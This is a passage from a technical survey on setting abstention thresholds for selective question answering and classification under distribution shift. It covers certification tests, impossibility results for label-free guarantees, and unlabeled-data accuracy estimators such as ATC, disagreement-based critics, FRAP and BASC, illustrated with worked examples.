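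errors + 1 ≤ α × answers

At a 10% limit, ten error-free answers are enough for the rule, compared with 29 for the Clopper-Pearson test. The rule needs fewer partly because it is designed to provide only the average guarantee, but Wang and colleagues show that it can fail to provide even that.

Wang and colleagues' counterexample has a 20% error limit, 25 labels and inputs in four confidence bands. From most to least confident, the model gets the first 10% of inputs right, the next 10% wrong, the next 40% right and the last 40% wrong. The calibration sample and the new inputs come from the same distribution, so there is no change of domain. The authors calculated the result exactly by going through all 3,276 ways 25 labels can fall into the four bands. The rule abstains on everything in 54% of samples. Averaged over all samples, coverage is 26.0% and selective error is 20.8%.

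The proof of the original rule used an argument for losses that always move in one direction as the threshold changes. But here, a more permissive threshold lowers the count when it admits a right answer and raises it when it admits a wrong one. The count can fall below the limit again by chance, and the rule selects the last threshold where it does. This choice favors the calibration inputs, so results on new inputs are worse on average.

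Exceeding the limit by 0.8 points on an artificial distribution disproves the general guarantee but does not show that the rule does much harm in practice. Wang and colleagues also tested the rule on 60 combinations of question set, model and error limit. The pooled error exceeded the limit in 21 of them, but variation between random splits could easily explain all but four of these excesses. Those four were all on TriviaQA.

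*Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (Lin and Dong, 2026) is one of two recent attempts to repair the rule. It requires the constraint to hold at the chosen threshold and at every stricter candidate, which rules out thresholds that pass only because of an isolated chance dip in the measured error. Lin and Dong claim control only as the sample size approaches infinity. With a 15% limit, the average error was 14.3% on a conversational question set and 13.8% on a medical one.

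Wang and colleagues instead certify a safe threshold with one set of labels and use a second set to move a limited distance beyond it. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, this raised coverage for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 from 67.3% to 77.5% at a 20% limit, but it took 6,572 labels. Learn then Test, an older framework that corrects for multiple tests and gives a high-probability guarantee, achieved higher coverage in 51 of the 60 combinations. A developer with a few hundred labels therefore seems to have little reason to give up the simple binomial test for an average guarantee.

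### From MMLU-Pro to ARC Challenge

Salem and colleagues compared several ways to set a threshold for Llama-3.1-8B on ARC Challenge, with a 10% limit and 95% confidence. The source domain was MMLU-Pro, a harder multiple-choice test with ten options per question. They used MMLU-Pro labels alone, the same labels weighted by an estimated density ratio, ARC labels alone, or pooled labels from both datasets. The table shows coverage on ARC.

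| ARC labels | MMLU-Pro labels | Reweighted MMLU-Pro labels | ARC labels only | Pooled labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28.8% | 37.8% | 0% | 28.8% |
| 25 | 28.8% | 37.8% | 0% | 32.7% |
| 50 | 28.7% | 37.7% | 27.7% | 33.7% |
| 100 | 28.7% | 37.7% | 55.9% | 35.8% |
| 250 | 28.7% | 37.7% | 68.2% | 38.6% |
| 500 | 28.8% | 37.7% | 70.4% | 41.7% |

With 25 ARC labels, coverage must be zero, because even 25 correct answers are too few to certify a threshold. With 50, the system must answer at least 29, or 58%, to certify one. Average coverage with 50 labels is 27.7%, which suggests that at most about half of the samples gave a usable threshold. With 500 labels, coverage matches the 69.5% that the model reached when calibrated on half of ARC.

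The results for small samples look somewhat better than they should, because the method again searched 100 thresholds without correcting for multiple testing. A Bonferroni correction for 100 candidates requires 73 error-free answers, so 50 labels could not have certified any threshold. Fixed-sequence testing could still have worked if the first candidate let the system answer about 60% of the questions.

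Pooling the MMLU-Pro and ARC labels gives more coverage than using ARC labels alone when there are 50 or fewer ARC labels, but much less when there are 100 or more. The model makes far more errors on MMLU-Pro, so including those labels leads to a stricter threshold. The pooled test certifies the error on a mixture of the two datasets, not on ARC alone, so its extra coverage with few labels comes without a guarantee for the target domain.

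Salem and colleagues report only coverage for this comparison, not error, but their other ARC results allow a rough estimate. With a threshold calibrated on ARC, Llama answered 69.5% of the questions with 6.7% error. With stricter thresholds for separate difficulty groups, it answered 47.5% with 2.0% error. The thresholds from MMLU-Pro and from pooled labels gave coverage below 42%, so their errors were probably well under the limit. If so, the old threshold was safe in this case but lost more than half of the available coverage, and 100 target labels were enough to recover most of it.

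For Qwen and Gemma, the MMLU-Pro labels gave no coverage on ARC. Salem and colleagues suggest that these models' scores shifted more between the two datasets. A simpler explanation is that there was no useful threshold to transfer, because the paper's appendix shows that both models get more than 56% of MMLU-Pro questions wrong and that none passes even on MMLU-Pro.

### Zero coverage on TriviaQA

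In a second experiment, Salem and colleagues moved from NQ Open, the set of search queries mentioned earlier, to TriviaQA. Coverage was zero for every threshold-setting method and every number of target labels up to 500. They conclude that open-domain question-answering tasks are "structurally incompatible for threshold transfer", because scores and error rates differ too much between datasets.

That cannot be the whole cause, because using only TriviaQA labels, which involves no transfer, also failed. With 500 labels, the test would have passed if the 30 or so most confident answers had all been right. The repeated failures therefore mean that errors were common even among the highest-scoring answers. The model may have made many confident mistakes, or the grading may have rejected correct answers that were worded unexpectedly. NQ Open thresholds might also transfer badly, but we can't tell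 from this experiment because no threshold worked even without transfer.

Wang and colleagues' results make it plausible that TriviaQA is simply hard to certify for small models. The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, answering from memory, got 45.3% of the questions right. With 3,486 labels from TriviaQA itself and a looser limit of 20%, they certified a threshold for this model in only 2 of 100 random splits. For the 32-billion-parameter version, which got 61.0% right, they certified one in all 100, with an average coverage of 37.2%. The scores separated right from wrong answers about as well on TriviaQA as on CommonsenseQA, so low accuracy was the more likely obstacle.

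However, their certificate is stricter than a binomial test. Without any certificate, the linear rule let the smaller model answer 34.7% of the questions with 19.9% error, so a usable threshold existed at the 20% limit. The models that Salem and colleagues tested may not have had one at the 10% limit. If the error rate among their most confident TriviaQA answers was above 10% at every threshold, more labels would not have helped.

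## What unlabeled target data can and cannot reveal

Certifying a threshold takes dozens or hundreds of target labels, while unlabeled target inputs often cost almost nothing. Whether enough unlabeled inputs can replace the labels depends on how much of each input the developer uses and what the developer is willing to assume about the labels.

### From confidence scores to whole inputs

Worlds A and B of the earlier example have the same confidence histogram, so a rule that sets τ from the scores alone chooses the same τ in both. No threshold meets a 10% error limit in World B, so such a rule can meet the limit in both worlds only by abstaining on every input, which gives up the 48% coverage available in World A. Collecting a million more scores wouldn't help, because they would show the same proportions in both worlds.

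The questions themselves may reveal more than their scores. Suppose the earlier split of the medium band into short and multi-step questions extends to all three bands:

| Band | Short source questions | Answered correctly | Multi-step source questions | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 400 | 395 | 100 | 85 |
| Medium | 150 | 135 | 150 | 105 |
| Low | 100 | 60 | 100 | 40 |

If World A keeps the source mix within each band, 410 of its 1,000 target questions are multi-step. If all the questions in World B are multi-step, a developer can easily tell the two worlds apart by sorting the unlabeled questions by type. The source labels for multi-step questions then give accuracies of 85%, 70% and 40%, which are the true figures for World B. But this method works only if the system is as accurate on multi-step questions in the target domain as in the source domain, and the developer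 can't confirm that from unlabeled questions.

Two versions of World B could have the same 1,000 questions, none of which includes a date. In one version the system gets 655 right, as before. In the other, recent events have made 100 of those correct answers wrong, so it gets 555 right. The system's answers, scores, internal activations and disagreements with other models depend only on the inputs, so they are identical in both versions. Even an infinite sample of unlabeled questions could not tell the two versions apart.

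Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that, even with perfect knowledge of the source distribution and the target inputs, one can determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy in the target domain only if the assumptions allow just one possible p(y|x) there. But to evaluate one particular selective predictor, a developer needs only the error rate among its accepted answers, not the probability of every label.

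### One set of inputs, two error rates

The earlier example of yes/no questions shows how much can depend on the assumption. A certain wording occurs in 60% of the "yes" questions and 20% of the "no" questions, and in 40% of all source questions. Suppose the model answers "yes" with 75% confidence when the wording is present and "no" with 67% confidence otherwise. In the target domain, the wording occurs in only 28% of questions.

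This drop could be due to covariate shift, in which case each kind of question would keep its old error rate. Label shift could explain it equally well if only a fifth of the target questions have the answer "yes".

| | Error under covariate shift | Error under label shift |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with the wording | 25% | 57% |
| Questions without it | 33% | 11% |
| All questions | 31% | 24% |

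With τ at 70%, the system gives only its "yes" answers, and its selective error is either 25% or, under label shift, 57%. Label shift also reverses the confidence ranking, so that less confident answers are more accurate. Yet the overall error is lower under label shift, so the developer could not detect the higher selective error from a good estimate of overall accuracy.

Garg and colleagues give a similar example with a mixture of two normal distributions. They conclude that no method can estimate accuracy correctly under both kinds of shift unless the developer knows which one occurred. Labeling even 30 "yes" answers from the target domain would help a lot, because about 8 would be wrong under covariate shift and about 17 under label shift.

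### Guarantees that must hold in every case

*Conformal Calibration Transfer* (Doula, 2026) proves an impossibility result for prediction sets, which are lists of labels meant to contain the correct one with a stated probability 1 − α. Suppose a method has labeled calibration data and unlabeled target inputs but no target labels. If its sets must meet this requirement however the target labels depend on the inputs, their expected size in the worst case is at least (1 − α)K, where K is the number of possible labels. With 100 labels and a required probability of 90%, that is at least 90 labels per set on average.

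The proof uses a case where each of the K labels is equally likely to be correct, whatever the input. A set Γ then contains the correct label with probability |Γ|/K. The average of |Γ|/K must be at least 1 − α, which gives the bound.

Even someone who knew that the labels were random would need sets this large, so this result alone is weaker than it sounds. But suppose the target labels were perfectly predictable, while the calibration data and target inputs stayed the same. The method couldn't distinguish this case from the random one, so it would still list 90 labels on average when one would be enough.

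Abstaining is like listing every label, because both avoid errors without giving a useful answer. But Doula's bound does not translate directly into a bound on coverage, because the error rate of prediction sets is measured over all inputs, while selective error is measured only over the inputs the system answers. Suppose a method lists a single label for half the inputs and every label for the other half, and the single labels are wrong 20% of the time. Its sets miss the correct label for only 10% of all inputs, but a system that answers only when the set has one label has a selective error of 20%.

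The random-world argument also applies to abstention. Any answer in that world is wrong with probability 1 − 1/K, which is 50% for two labels and 99% for 100. A selective predictor with a 10% limit on the error rate among its answers therefore breaks the limit if it answers anything. If its guarantee must hold in every possible world, it has to abstain on everything, even in worlds where the model is excellent. If the guarantee only needs to hold with 95% confidence, the predictor may answer something in at most 5% of samples.

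A guarantee that a model can meet by always abstaining is valid but useless. To prevent this, *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) also requires that the model seldom abstain on inputs from the source domain. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) states that a guarantee under arbitrary shift needs either structural assumptions or permission not to act on some inputs.

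Doula's own method learns to translate source inputs into target ones from unlabeled pairs that show the same thing, such as a radar image and an ordinary image of the same ground. The source labels then apply to the translated inputs. To allow for bad translations, the method compares the model's confidence on translated and real target inputs and subtracts the gap from the permitted error. This is valid if confidence falls by a comparable amount whenever the scores of the correct labels worsen.

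Without the correction, the sets in 11 of 328 test configurations contained the correct label at least one percentage point less often than required. The correction fixed all 11 but made the sets 1.82 times as large on average. When the domain changed from radar to ordinary images, the measured gap was 32 points, which exceeded the permitted error of 10%. The method therefore used its strictest setting and listed 2.51 labels on average, compared with 1.02 for calibration with target labels. According to Doula, a shift that doesn't affect the confidence scores would be hard to detect this way.

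### When inputs and labels shift together

Completely random labels are an extreme case. In *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) obtained an impossibility result by changing the labels in just one region of the inputs. They require prediction sets to contain the correct label at a stated rate for each class, so good results on common classes can't offset failures on rare ones.

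Suppose 20% of target scans show obvious pneumonia and another 20% show a faint shadow that the model considers unlike pneumonia. If all the faint shadows are pneumonia, they make up half of its cases, so the method must list pneumonia for at least 80% of them to catch 90% of cases. But the same scans could occur when none of the shadows is pneumonia, and those entries would then add an average of 0.16 useless labels per scan. Han and colleagues proved that every method without target labels adds useless labels like these if it must be valid in both situations.

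A selective predictor loses coverage mainly in the ambiguous region. Suppose 20% of scans show a faint shadow, the model calls all of them healthy, and it is known to be wrong on 5% of the other scans. To keep errors within 10% of the scans it answers, whether the shadows are all harmless or all disease, the model can answer faint-shadow scans amounting to at most 4.4% of all scans. This limits its total coverage to 84.4%. If the shadows are in fact harmless, it could have answered every scan and stayed within the limit.

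Target labels resolve the ambiguity, but a guarantee for every class needs many of them. With 60 classes, a 10% limit and 95% confidence, Han and colleagues' procedure needs 74 labels per class, or 4,440 labels, to set a finite threshold for each class, whereas the binomial test for a single overall threshold can pass with 29 answered inputs. To place the class thresholds within ε of their ideal values, the number of labels per class must grow in proportion to (log K)/ε², where K is the number of classes.

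### Are real shifts this bad?

In *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) argue against assuming worst-case labels, because nobody chooses real labels to make a particular classifier fail. With worst-case labels, accuracy in a new domain would be 0%, which practically never happens.

They use this idea to bound the error without target labels. They train a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the model on source inputs and disagree with it as much as possible on target inputs. They then assume that the true labels don't produce a larger gap between the two domains than the critic does. Apart from a term for sampling error, this gives

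target error ≤ source error + (critic's disagreement on target inputs − its disagreement on source inputs)

In tests on 11 image benchmarks, the bound held for 98.9% of predictions with ordinary training methods. An estimator by Garg and colleagues, which was not designed as a bound, estimated an error at least as high as the true error in only 30% of cases. However, the bound differed from the true error by 15.0 points on average, compared with 6.7 for the estimator.

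This is good evidence that unlabeled data can reveal large drops in the overall accuracy of image classifiers. It is less helpful for choosing τ, because a bound on overall error does not identify which answers are wrong. If at most 15% of all answers are wrong and the system returns 80% of them, selective error could be as high as 18.75%. Image benchmarks tend to keep the labeling rule fixed (a blurred photograph of a dog is still labeled "dog"), so they provide little evidence about questions whose answers have changed.

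The bound was less reliable after domain-adversarial training, which teaches a model to represent source and target inputs in ways that are hard to tell apart. It held in only 75% of these cases, probably because the training had removed differences that the critic needed.

Even a shift far from the worst case can make a selective predictor unusable. Accuracy in each band is only 10 or 11 points lower in World B than in World A, but this is enough to leave no coverage at a 10% error limit.

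Han and colleagues' experiments with real data also had mixed results. They used source labels to set a separate threshold for each class, aiming for prediction sets that contained the correct label 90% of the time. On corrupted images, this raised the rate for the worst class from 39% to 67%. When they applied an action-recognition model to recordings from another dataset and sensor, the overall rate was only 49%, and the sets for the worst class almost never contained the correct label. Someone with only the source thresholds could not have predicted which result would occur.

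### Assumptions that make the error computable

Rosenfeld and Garg accept that no bound is possible without assumptions. Three common assumptions each make selective error computable at any τ, given enough data:

| Assumption | How to compute selective error | A realistic failure | Can unlabeled data expose it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift with overlap | Weight source examples by the density ratio | Correct answers change over time, or a new kind of input appears | Often for new inputs, but not for changed answers |
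| Label shift | Estimate target class shares and reweight the source classes | A new disease appears | Only if no mix of the source classes fits the target inputs |
| Stable link between confidence and accuracy | Apply source accuracy at each score to the target scores | Questions with the same score become harder | Not from scores, though whole inputs may give a warning |

Overlap means that every kind of input in the target domain also occurs in the source domain. With w(x) = q(x)/p(x) as the density ratio, selective error under covariate shift is

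E[w(x) × 1{accepted and wrong}] / E[w(x) × 1{accepted}]

where both averages run over labeled source examples and 1{…} is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Only the accepted inputs need to overlap with the source domain, since the system can abstain on the rest.

Under label shift, any change in the inputs must come from a change in the class shares, as *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (2026) points out. In the yes/no example, the target share π of "yes" questions must satisfy 0.28 = 0.6π + 0.2(1 − π), so π is 20%. The overall error is then

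π × (1 − true-positive rate) + (1 − π) × false-positive rate = 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 24%

*Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) proves a version of this formula for populations in which class shares change differently in each group. Applying the same reweighting to accepted answers gives the selective error. *A General Framework for Abstention Under Label Shift* (2018) proposes abstention rules that adapt to an unknown change in class shares.

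Unlabeled data can sometimes disprove label shift. In the example, under label shift the wording must occur in between 20% and 60% of target questions, whatever the class shares, so a frequency of 70% would rule label shift out. The observed 28% fits both label shift and covariate shift. *Semiparametric Learning from Open-Set Label Shift Data* (2025) explains that if the target data include a class missing from the source data, the class shares are not identifiable without further assumptions. For example, if scans of a new disease resemble a mix of familiar conditions, a developer could mistake the new disease for a change in how common those conditions are.

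The third assumption holds in World A, where the source accuracies and the target histogram give the correct selective error of 13.1%, but it fails in World B. Koh and colleagues cite evidence that confidence estimates drift over time, and unfamiliar kinds of input can also weaken the link between confidence and accuracy. On a set of animal images, Garg and colleagues' estimator, which relies on that link, was off by an average of 4.2 points for familiar subgroups and 11.4 points for new ones.

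Other methods allow more complicated shifts but restrict their size or form. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) limits how far the inputs within each class can move and derives a lower bound on how often prediction sets contain the correct label. A developer can't measure that movement directly without target labels, so the limit has to come from other knowledge.

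Choi (2026), in *Conformal Prediction under Exponential-Tilt Joint Shift*, assumes a formula for how the frequency of each input-label pair changes, then chooses the parameter values that best reproduce the distribution of target inputs. Even if the formula is right, several sets of values may fit equally well. For example, if labels are independent of inputs in the source domain, a change in class shares does not change the distribution of inputs.

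Choi used the fitted formula to reweight the calibration data, then tested whether also using it to adjust the model's predictions helped. In a simulation where the formula was right and the inputs were informative about the change in outcomes, the adjustment shortened prediction sets by about 30%, and the sets still contained the true value at close to the intended rate. When the inputs carried little of this information, the sets could contain the true value substantially less often. On real data, the adjustment had no consistent benefit. How to tell, without target labels, when to use the adjustment remains an open problem.

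## Estimating accuracy without labels to set the threshold

If the link between confidence and accuracy is stable across domains, a developer can estimate accuracy from unlabeled target inputs and look for a τ that keeps the estimated selective error within the limit. Most published estimators predict accuracy over all inputs, including those a selective predictor would abstain on. Choosing τ with them takes an extra step, which hardly any of the experiments below tested.

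### Three estimates from confidence scores

Let c(x) be the model's highest softmax probability on input x. The two simplest estimates are:

- average confidence: estimated target accuracy = mean of c(x) over target inputs
- difference of confidences: estimated target accuracy = source accuracy + (mean of c(x) over target inputs − mean of c(x) over source inputs)

Average confidence estimates accuracy correctly if the model is calibrated on the target domain. Difference of confidences also works for an overconfident model if the overconfidence is equally large in both domains. Suppose a model is 82% accurate on the source domain with a mean confidence of 90%, and its mean confidence falls to 84% on the target domain. Average confidence then predicts 84% accuracy, and difference of confidences predicts 76%.

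Garg and colleagues proposed average thresholded confidence (ATC), which uses a cut-off t instead of the values of the probabilities:

- choose t so that the share of source scores below t = the source error rate
- estimated target error = the share of target scores below t

In the running example, the source error is 18% and the low band holds 20% of source questions. The cut-off t therefore falls inside the low band, with nine-tenths of the band's source questions below it. If scores within each band are distributed the same way in both domains, 27% of target questions score below t, so ATC predicts 73.0% accuracy. Actual accuracy is 75.8% in World A and 65.5% in World B. Source-calibrated average confidence, which replaces each score with the source accuracy in its band, predicts 75.8% in both worlds.

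ATC estimates the number of errors correctly when there are as many right answers below t as wrong answers above it. On the source data, the system gets 90 of the 180 questions below t right and 90 of the questions above t wrong. On the target domain, the two counts may not be equal. In World A, 135 answers below t are right and 107 above it are wrong, so ATC predicts 28 errors too many. In World B, the counts are 108 and 183, so it predicts 75 too few.

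Garg and colleagues proved that the cancellation still holds under one kind of shift. In their model, the classifier uses two features, one that always determines the class and one that is only correlated with it. If only the strength of that correlation changes, ATC's estimate converges to the true accuracy as the number of samples grows. If the feature that determines the class takes a narrower range of values in the target domain, ATC can overestimate accuracy, because there are fewer low-scoring correct predictions to offset the confident errors.

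*On Orderings of Probability Vectors and Unsupervised Performance Estimation* (Maaz, Qiao and colleagues, 2023) proved that ATC depends on how the inputs are ranked, not on the scores themselves. With two classes, the highest probability, the entropy and most other common scores give the same ranking, and so the same estimate, but with three or more classes they can differ. For example, the predictions (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.5, 0) have the same highest probability, but the second has lower entropy and so counts as more confident under that score. Maaz and colleagues compared such scores on tweets and banking queries, using each dataset's own test split, and found only small differences.

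### How far off the estimates are

Garg and colleagues measured the error in estimated overall accuracy, not selective error. They first used source labels to rescale the softmax probabilities. The table gives the average absolute error in percentage points, with entropy as the score for ATC.

| Target data | Average confidence | Difference of confidences | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural variants | 6.0 | 5.8 | 0.8 |
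| CIFAR-10, natural variant | 6.9 | 6.1 | 2.9 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Digits from other collections | 14.8 | 14.6 | 3.5 |
| Objects, familiar subgroups | 16.1 | 15.6 | 10.3 |
| Objects, new subgroups | 29.9 | 29.3 | 18.3 |

They also tested a method close to source-calibrated average confidence. It reweights source examples so that their confidence scores match those of the target domain. Its estimates were off by 6.5 points on the ImageNet variants and 31.5 points on the new subgroups of objects. ATC had smaller errors, even though the calibrated estimate is exact in World A and ATC is not. A plausible reason is that real shifts often lower accuracy at a given score, as in World B. ATC underestimates accuracy in World A, which partly offsets the drop it can't detect in World B.

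Average confidence usually overestimates accuracy. In Rosenfeld and Garg's image tests, it did so in 88% of cases with ordinary training. The average overestimate was 11.8 points, compared with 8.4 points for ATC. These are errors in estimated overall accuracy, but at a chosen τ, overestimating accuracy would be worse than underestimating it, because it breaks the error limit instead of just lowering coverage.

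A developer with labels from other shifted domains can fit a correction to the accuracy estimate. Garg and colleagues did this for the difference-of-confidences estimate on a set of animal images, using shifted images of familiar subgroups. The correction reduced the estimate's error on new subgroups from 24.4 to 13.3 points, but ATC's error was only 10.2 points without a correction.

The estimators also fail under some kinds of shift. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) estimated the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of a model that predicts which customers will cancel a subscription. Reweighting source examples gave an average error of 0.01 when customers' behavior had changed, but 0.16 when a simulated database fault had replaced half the activity records with zeros. In the second case, assuming no change gave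 a smaller error of 0.09.

### From overall accuracy to a threshold

As the yes/no example showed, selective error can exceed the limit even when the estimate of overall accuracy is exact. This can happen even if the ranking stays intact. Suppose that in World A accuracy fell by 6 points in the high and medium bands and rose by 14 points in the low band. The system would make 42 more errors in the upper two bands and 42 fewer in the low band, so overall accuracy would remain 75.8%. But selective error at the old threshold would rise from 13.1% to 19.1%.

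ATC's original cut-off doesn't help here because it lies in the low band, below the old threshold. Every accepted answer scores above it, so ATC with this cut-off would predict no errors among them.

For each τ, the developer has to refit the cut-off on the source examples that the system accepts. At the old threshold, the system accepts 800 source questions and gets 80 wrong, so the new cut-off must have 80 accepted source questions below it, or 26.7% of the medium band. In the target domain, the same share of the medium band is about 107 of the 700 accepted questions, which gives a predicted selective error of 15.2%, or 84.8% accuracy. The true accuracy is 86.9% in World A and 76.4% in World B. Source-calibrated average confidence predicts 86.9% in both.

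To choose a threshold for an error limit α, the developer can scan τ as follows:

1. Score a set of labeled source examples that the model did not train on, and a set of unlabeled target inputs.
2. List candidate thresholds, leaving out those at which the system accepts too few examples from either set to give a stable estimate.
3. For each candidate τ, keep the source examples with g(x) ≥ τ and compute their error rate e(τ).
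4. Find the cut-off t(τ) below which a share e(τ) of these accepted source examples fall.
5. Estimate selective error on the target domain as the share of accepted target inputs that score below t(τ):

   estimated selective error = number of target inputs with τ ≤ g(x) < t(τ) / number with g(x) ≥ τ

6. Choose the lowest τ whose estimate is at most α. If there is none, abstain on everything.

For source-calibrated average confidence, steps 3 to 5 are simpler. The developer uses source labels to fit a map from score to accuracy, then subtracts the average mapped accuracy over the accepted target inputs from one to estimate the error rate.

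The table shows what the scan would select in the running example with a 10% limit, if accuracy is constant within each band. Since both worlds have the same scores, each estimator leads to the same coverage in both.

| Estimator | Coverage chosen | True selective error, World A | True selective error, World B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refitted ATC | 33.3% | 5.6% | 16.5% |
| Source-calibrated average confidence | 48.0% | 10.0% | 20.6% |

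In World A, average confidence gains all the coverage that changing τ can provide, while ATC gains 15 points less. In World B, both methods exceed the limit, ATC by a smaller margin.

Refitted ATC can be unreliable at strict thresholds. If the system makes no errors on the source examples it accepts, e(τ) is zero, and the estimated target error is also zero regardless of the target scores. A developer should require at least a few source errors among the accepted examples before trusting the estimate. Scanning many thresholds also favors those whose estimates are too low by chance, for the same reason that an uncorrected search weakens a certificate.

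Garg and colleagues tested ATC's estimates of overall accuracy, not this refitted version, so their results do not show how often the chosen τ would meet its limit. It is safer to use the scan to propose a threshold than to certify one. Because the scan uses no target labels, the developer can then label a few randomly chosen target examples and test the chosen τ with the ordinary binomial bound, without correcting for the search.

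### Disagreement between models

Another source of evidence is a second model trained on the same data with different random choices. If f′ is the second model, the estimate is

estimated target error = P(f(x) ≠ f′(x)) over target inputs

To choose τ, a developer would compute the share of accepted inputs on which f and f′ disagree. This underestimates error if the two models make the same mistakes. Suppose f gets 15 of 100 accepted answers wrong, and f′ repeats 10 of those mistakes and gets 3 others wrong. The models disagree on only 8 answers, so the estimate is 8% when the true selective error is 15%.

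Garg and colleagues tested how well this method estimates overall accuracy. Its estimates were off by an average of 4.8 points on the natural variant of CIFAR-10, compared with 2.9 for ATC. They were off by 17.9 points on Amazon reviews and 24.4 on digits from other collections. The method also takes twice as much training.

#### Ensembles that flag individual errors

Chen, the lead author of *ASPEST*, adapts the extra models to the target domain in *Robust Deep Learning Under Distribution Shift* (Chen, 2023). The method trains an ensemble of N models on labeled source examples and on target inputs with pseudo-labels, meaning labels predicted by the models themselves. It repeats this for T rounds and minimizes

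loss on source labels + γ × loss on pseudo-labels

where γ controls how much the pseudo-labels count. The method flags a deployed model's answer as a likely error when the ensemble contradicts it, and the share of flagged answers estimates the error rate. Unlike the estimates so far, this also indicates which answers to withhold.

Chen measured the error in estimated accuracy and an F1 score for the flagged errors, which combines the share of flagged answers that are wrong with the share of wrong answers that the method flags. Neither measures selective error. The system makes 345 errors in World B. Suppose an ensemble flags 345 answers there and 240 of them are wrong. The estimate of overall accuracy is then perfect, and the F1 score is a respectable 70%. But if the system abstains on the flagged answers, 105 of the remaining 655 are wrong, a selective error of 16%.

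#### An upper bound from a hostile critic

In Rosenfeld and Garg's bound, described earlier, a critic takes the place of the second model. It is a linear classifier that takes the network's internal features or raw outputs. On target inputs, where it should contradict f, its training loss is

log(1 + exp(h_y − average of the critic's other raw outputs)) / log 2

where y is the class that f predicts and h_y is the critic's raw output for that class. The loss falls as the critic favors other classes. Rosenfeld and Garg train several critics and keep the one with the largest gap in disagreement between the two domains on held-out data.

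They bound overall error, but for a τ fixed in advance the same derivation applies to accepted inputs alone:

target selective error ≤ source selective error + (critic's disagreement on accepted target inputs − its disagreement on accepted source inputs) + √[(n_S + 4n_T) ln(1/δ) / (2 n_S n_T)]

Here n_S and n_T are the numbers of accepted source and target examples, and the bound may fail with probability δ. As before, the true labels must not create a larger gap between the domains than the critic does, but this condition now has to hold among accepted inputs.

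The last term of the bound is large unless the system accepts many examples. If the system in the running example answers only the high band, it accepts 500 source and 300 target questions. With δ = 5%, the last term is 13.0 points. The source error in that band is 4%, so the bound is 17% even if the critic finds no difference between the domains. Reducing the last term to 2 points takes about 18,700 accepted examples from each domain, and the source examples need labels. Scanning several thresholds would take even more, because the developer has to divide δ among them.

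Rosenfeld and Garg's results given earlier are for critics that take the raw outputs. With the full internal features, the bound held in every case with ordinary training but was off by an average of 28.1 points. Without the last term, the version based on raw outputs was off by 8.3 points but held in 75.6% of cases. Rosenfeld and Garg tested only bounds on overall error, so none of these success rates is the chance that a chosen τ meets its limit. The true labels might satisfy the condition over all inputs but violate it among the confident ones.

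### A foundation model as a reference

The estimators so far learn only from the source data and the unlabeled target inputs, so they can miss the same things the deployed model misses. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces Fused Reference Alignment Prediction (FRAP), which compares an image classifier with an outside reference model, either CLIP or SigLIP. Both were trained on large collections of captioned images and can classify an image by matching it to the class names.

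FRAP works in four steps:

1. Rescale the reference model's outputs so that its predicted probabilities on the target inputs are as close as possible to the classifier's. Without this, CLIP gives almost the same probability to every class.
2. Average the two models' predictions for each input, giving more weight to the more confident model.
3. Score each input by the sum, over all classes, of the classifier's probability times the averaged probability. The score is high when the classifier is confident and the average supports its answer.
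4. Find a cut-off on source labels and count the target inputs below it, as in ATC.

Li and colleagues tested FRAP in 18 image settings and measured only the error in estimated accuracy. With CLIP, FRAP's estimates were off by an average of 6.5 points, compared with 6.7 for the next-best method and about 8.5 for ATC. FRAP had the smallest error in 6 of the 18 settings. With SigLIP, its average error was 7.3 points.

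The reference model accounts for only part of the gain over ATC. Treating CLIP's answers as the true labels gave an error of 10.3 points, so FRAP improves on CLIP alone. Even when Li and colleagues replaced the reference with random predictions, FRAP's error was 8.1 points, slightly lower than ATC's. Fitting the rescaling on target inputs did not always help. With SigLIP, using a fixed setting instead reduced the error from 7.3 to 5.7 points.

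The rankings of these methods also vary between studies, so a developer can't safely pick an estimator from a published average. On digits, Li and colleagues found that average confidence was off by 2.0 points and the entropy version of ATC by 13.8. Garg and colleagues had found nearly the reverse, with average confidence off by 14.8 points and ATC by 3.5. The two teams used different networks, and Li and colleagues included versions saved at different stages of training.

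To choose τ with FRAP, one would refit its cut-off on accepted source examples, as with ATC. The cut-off applies to FRAP's own score, while τ applies to g, so an answer can be confident enough to pass τ and still count as a likely error because CLIP disagrees. That could help in World B, where g gives no warning. Li and colleagues did not test this use of FRAP, and leave extending the method to language for future work.

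### Agreement between sampled answers

A language model that writes out its reasoning can give different answers to the same question when it samples its output at random. Answers it repeats often are more likely to be correct, but measuring that frequency takes many samples per question. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) introduces Binary Agreement for Self-consistency Calibration (BASC), a method that learns from only two samples per question.

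Let a be the answer to question x, and let its self-consistency S be the probability that a new sample gives an equivalent answer. A single extra sample gives B = 1 if the two answers agree and B = 0 if not. For one question B is a crude estimate of S, but its average over many questions with the same confidence score U is right:

E[B | U] = E[S | U]

BASC first learns a score U that predicts agreement, using logistic regression on the model's internal state at the end of its response. On separate questions, it then fits a rising step function from U to the observed rate of agreement. If the two answers agreed on 60 of 100 questions in one step, every later answer in that step gets a confidence of 60%. Once in use, BASC needs only one response per question.

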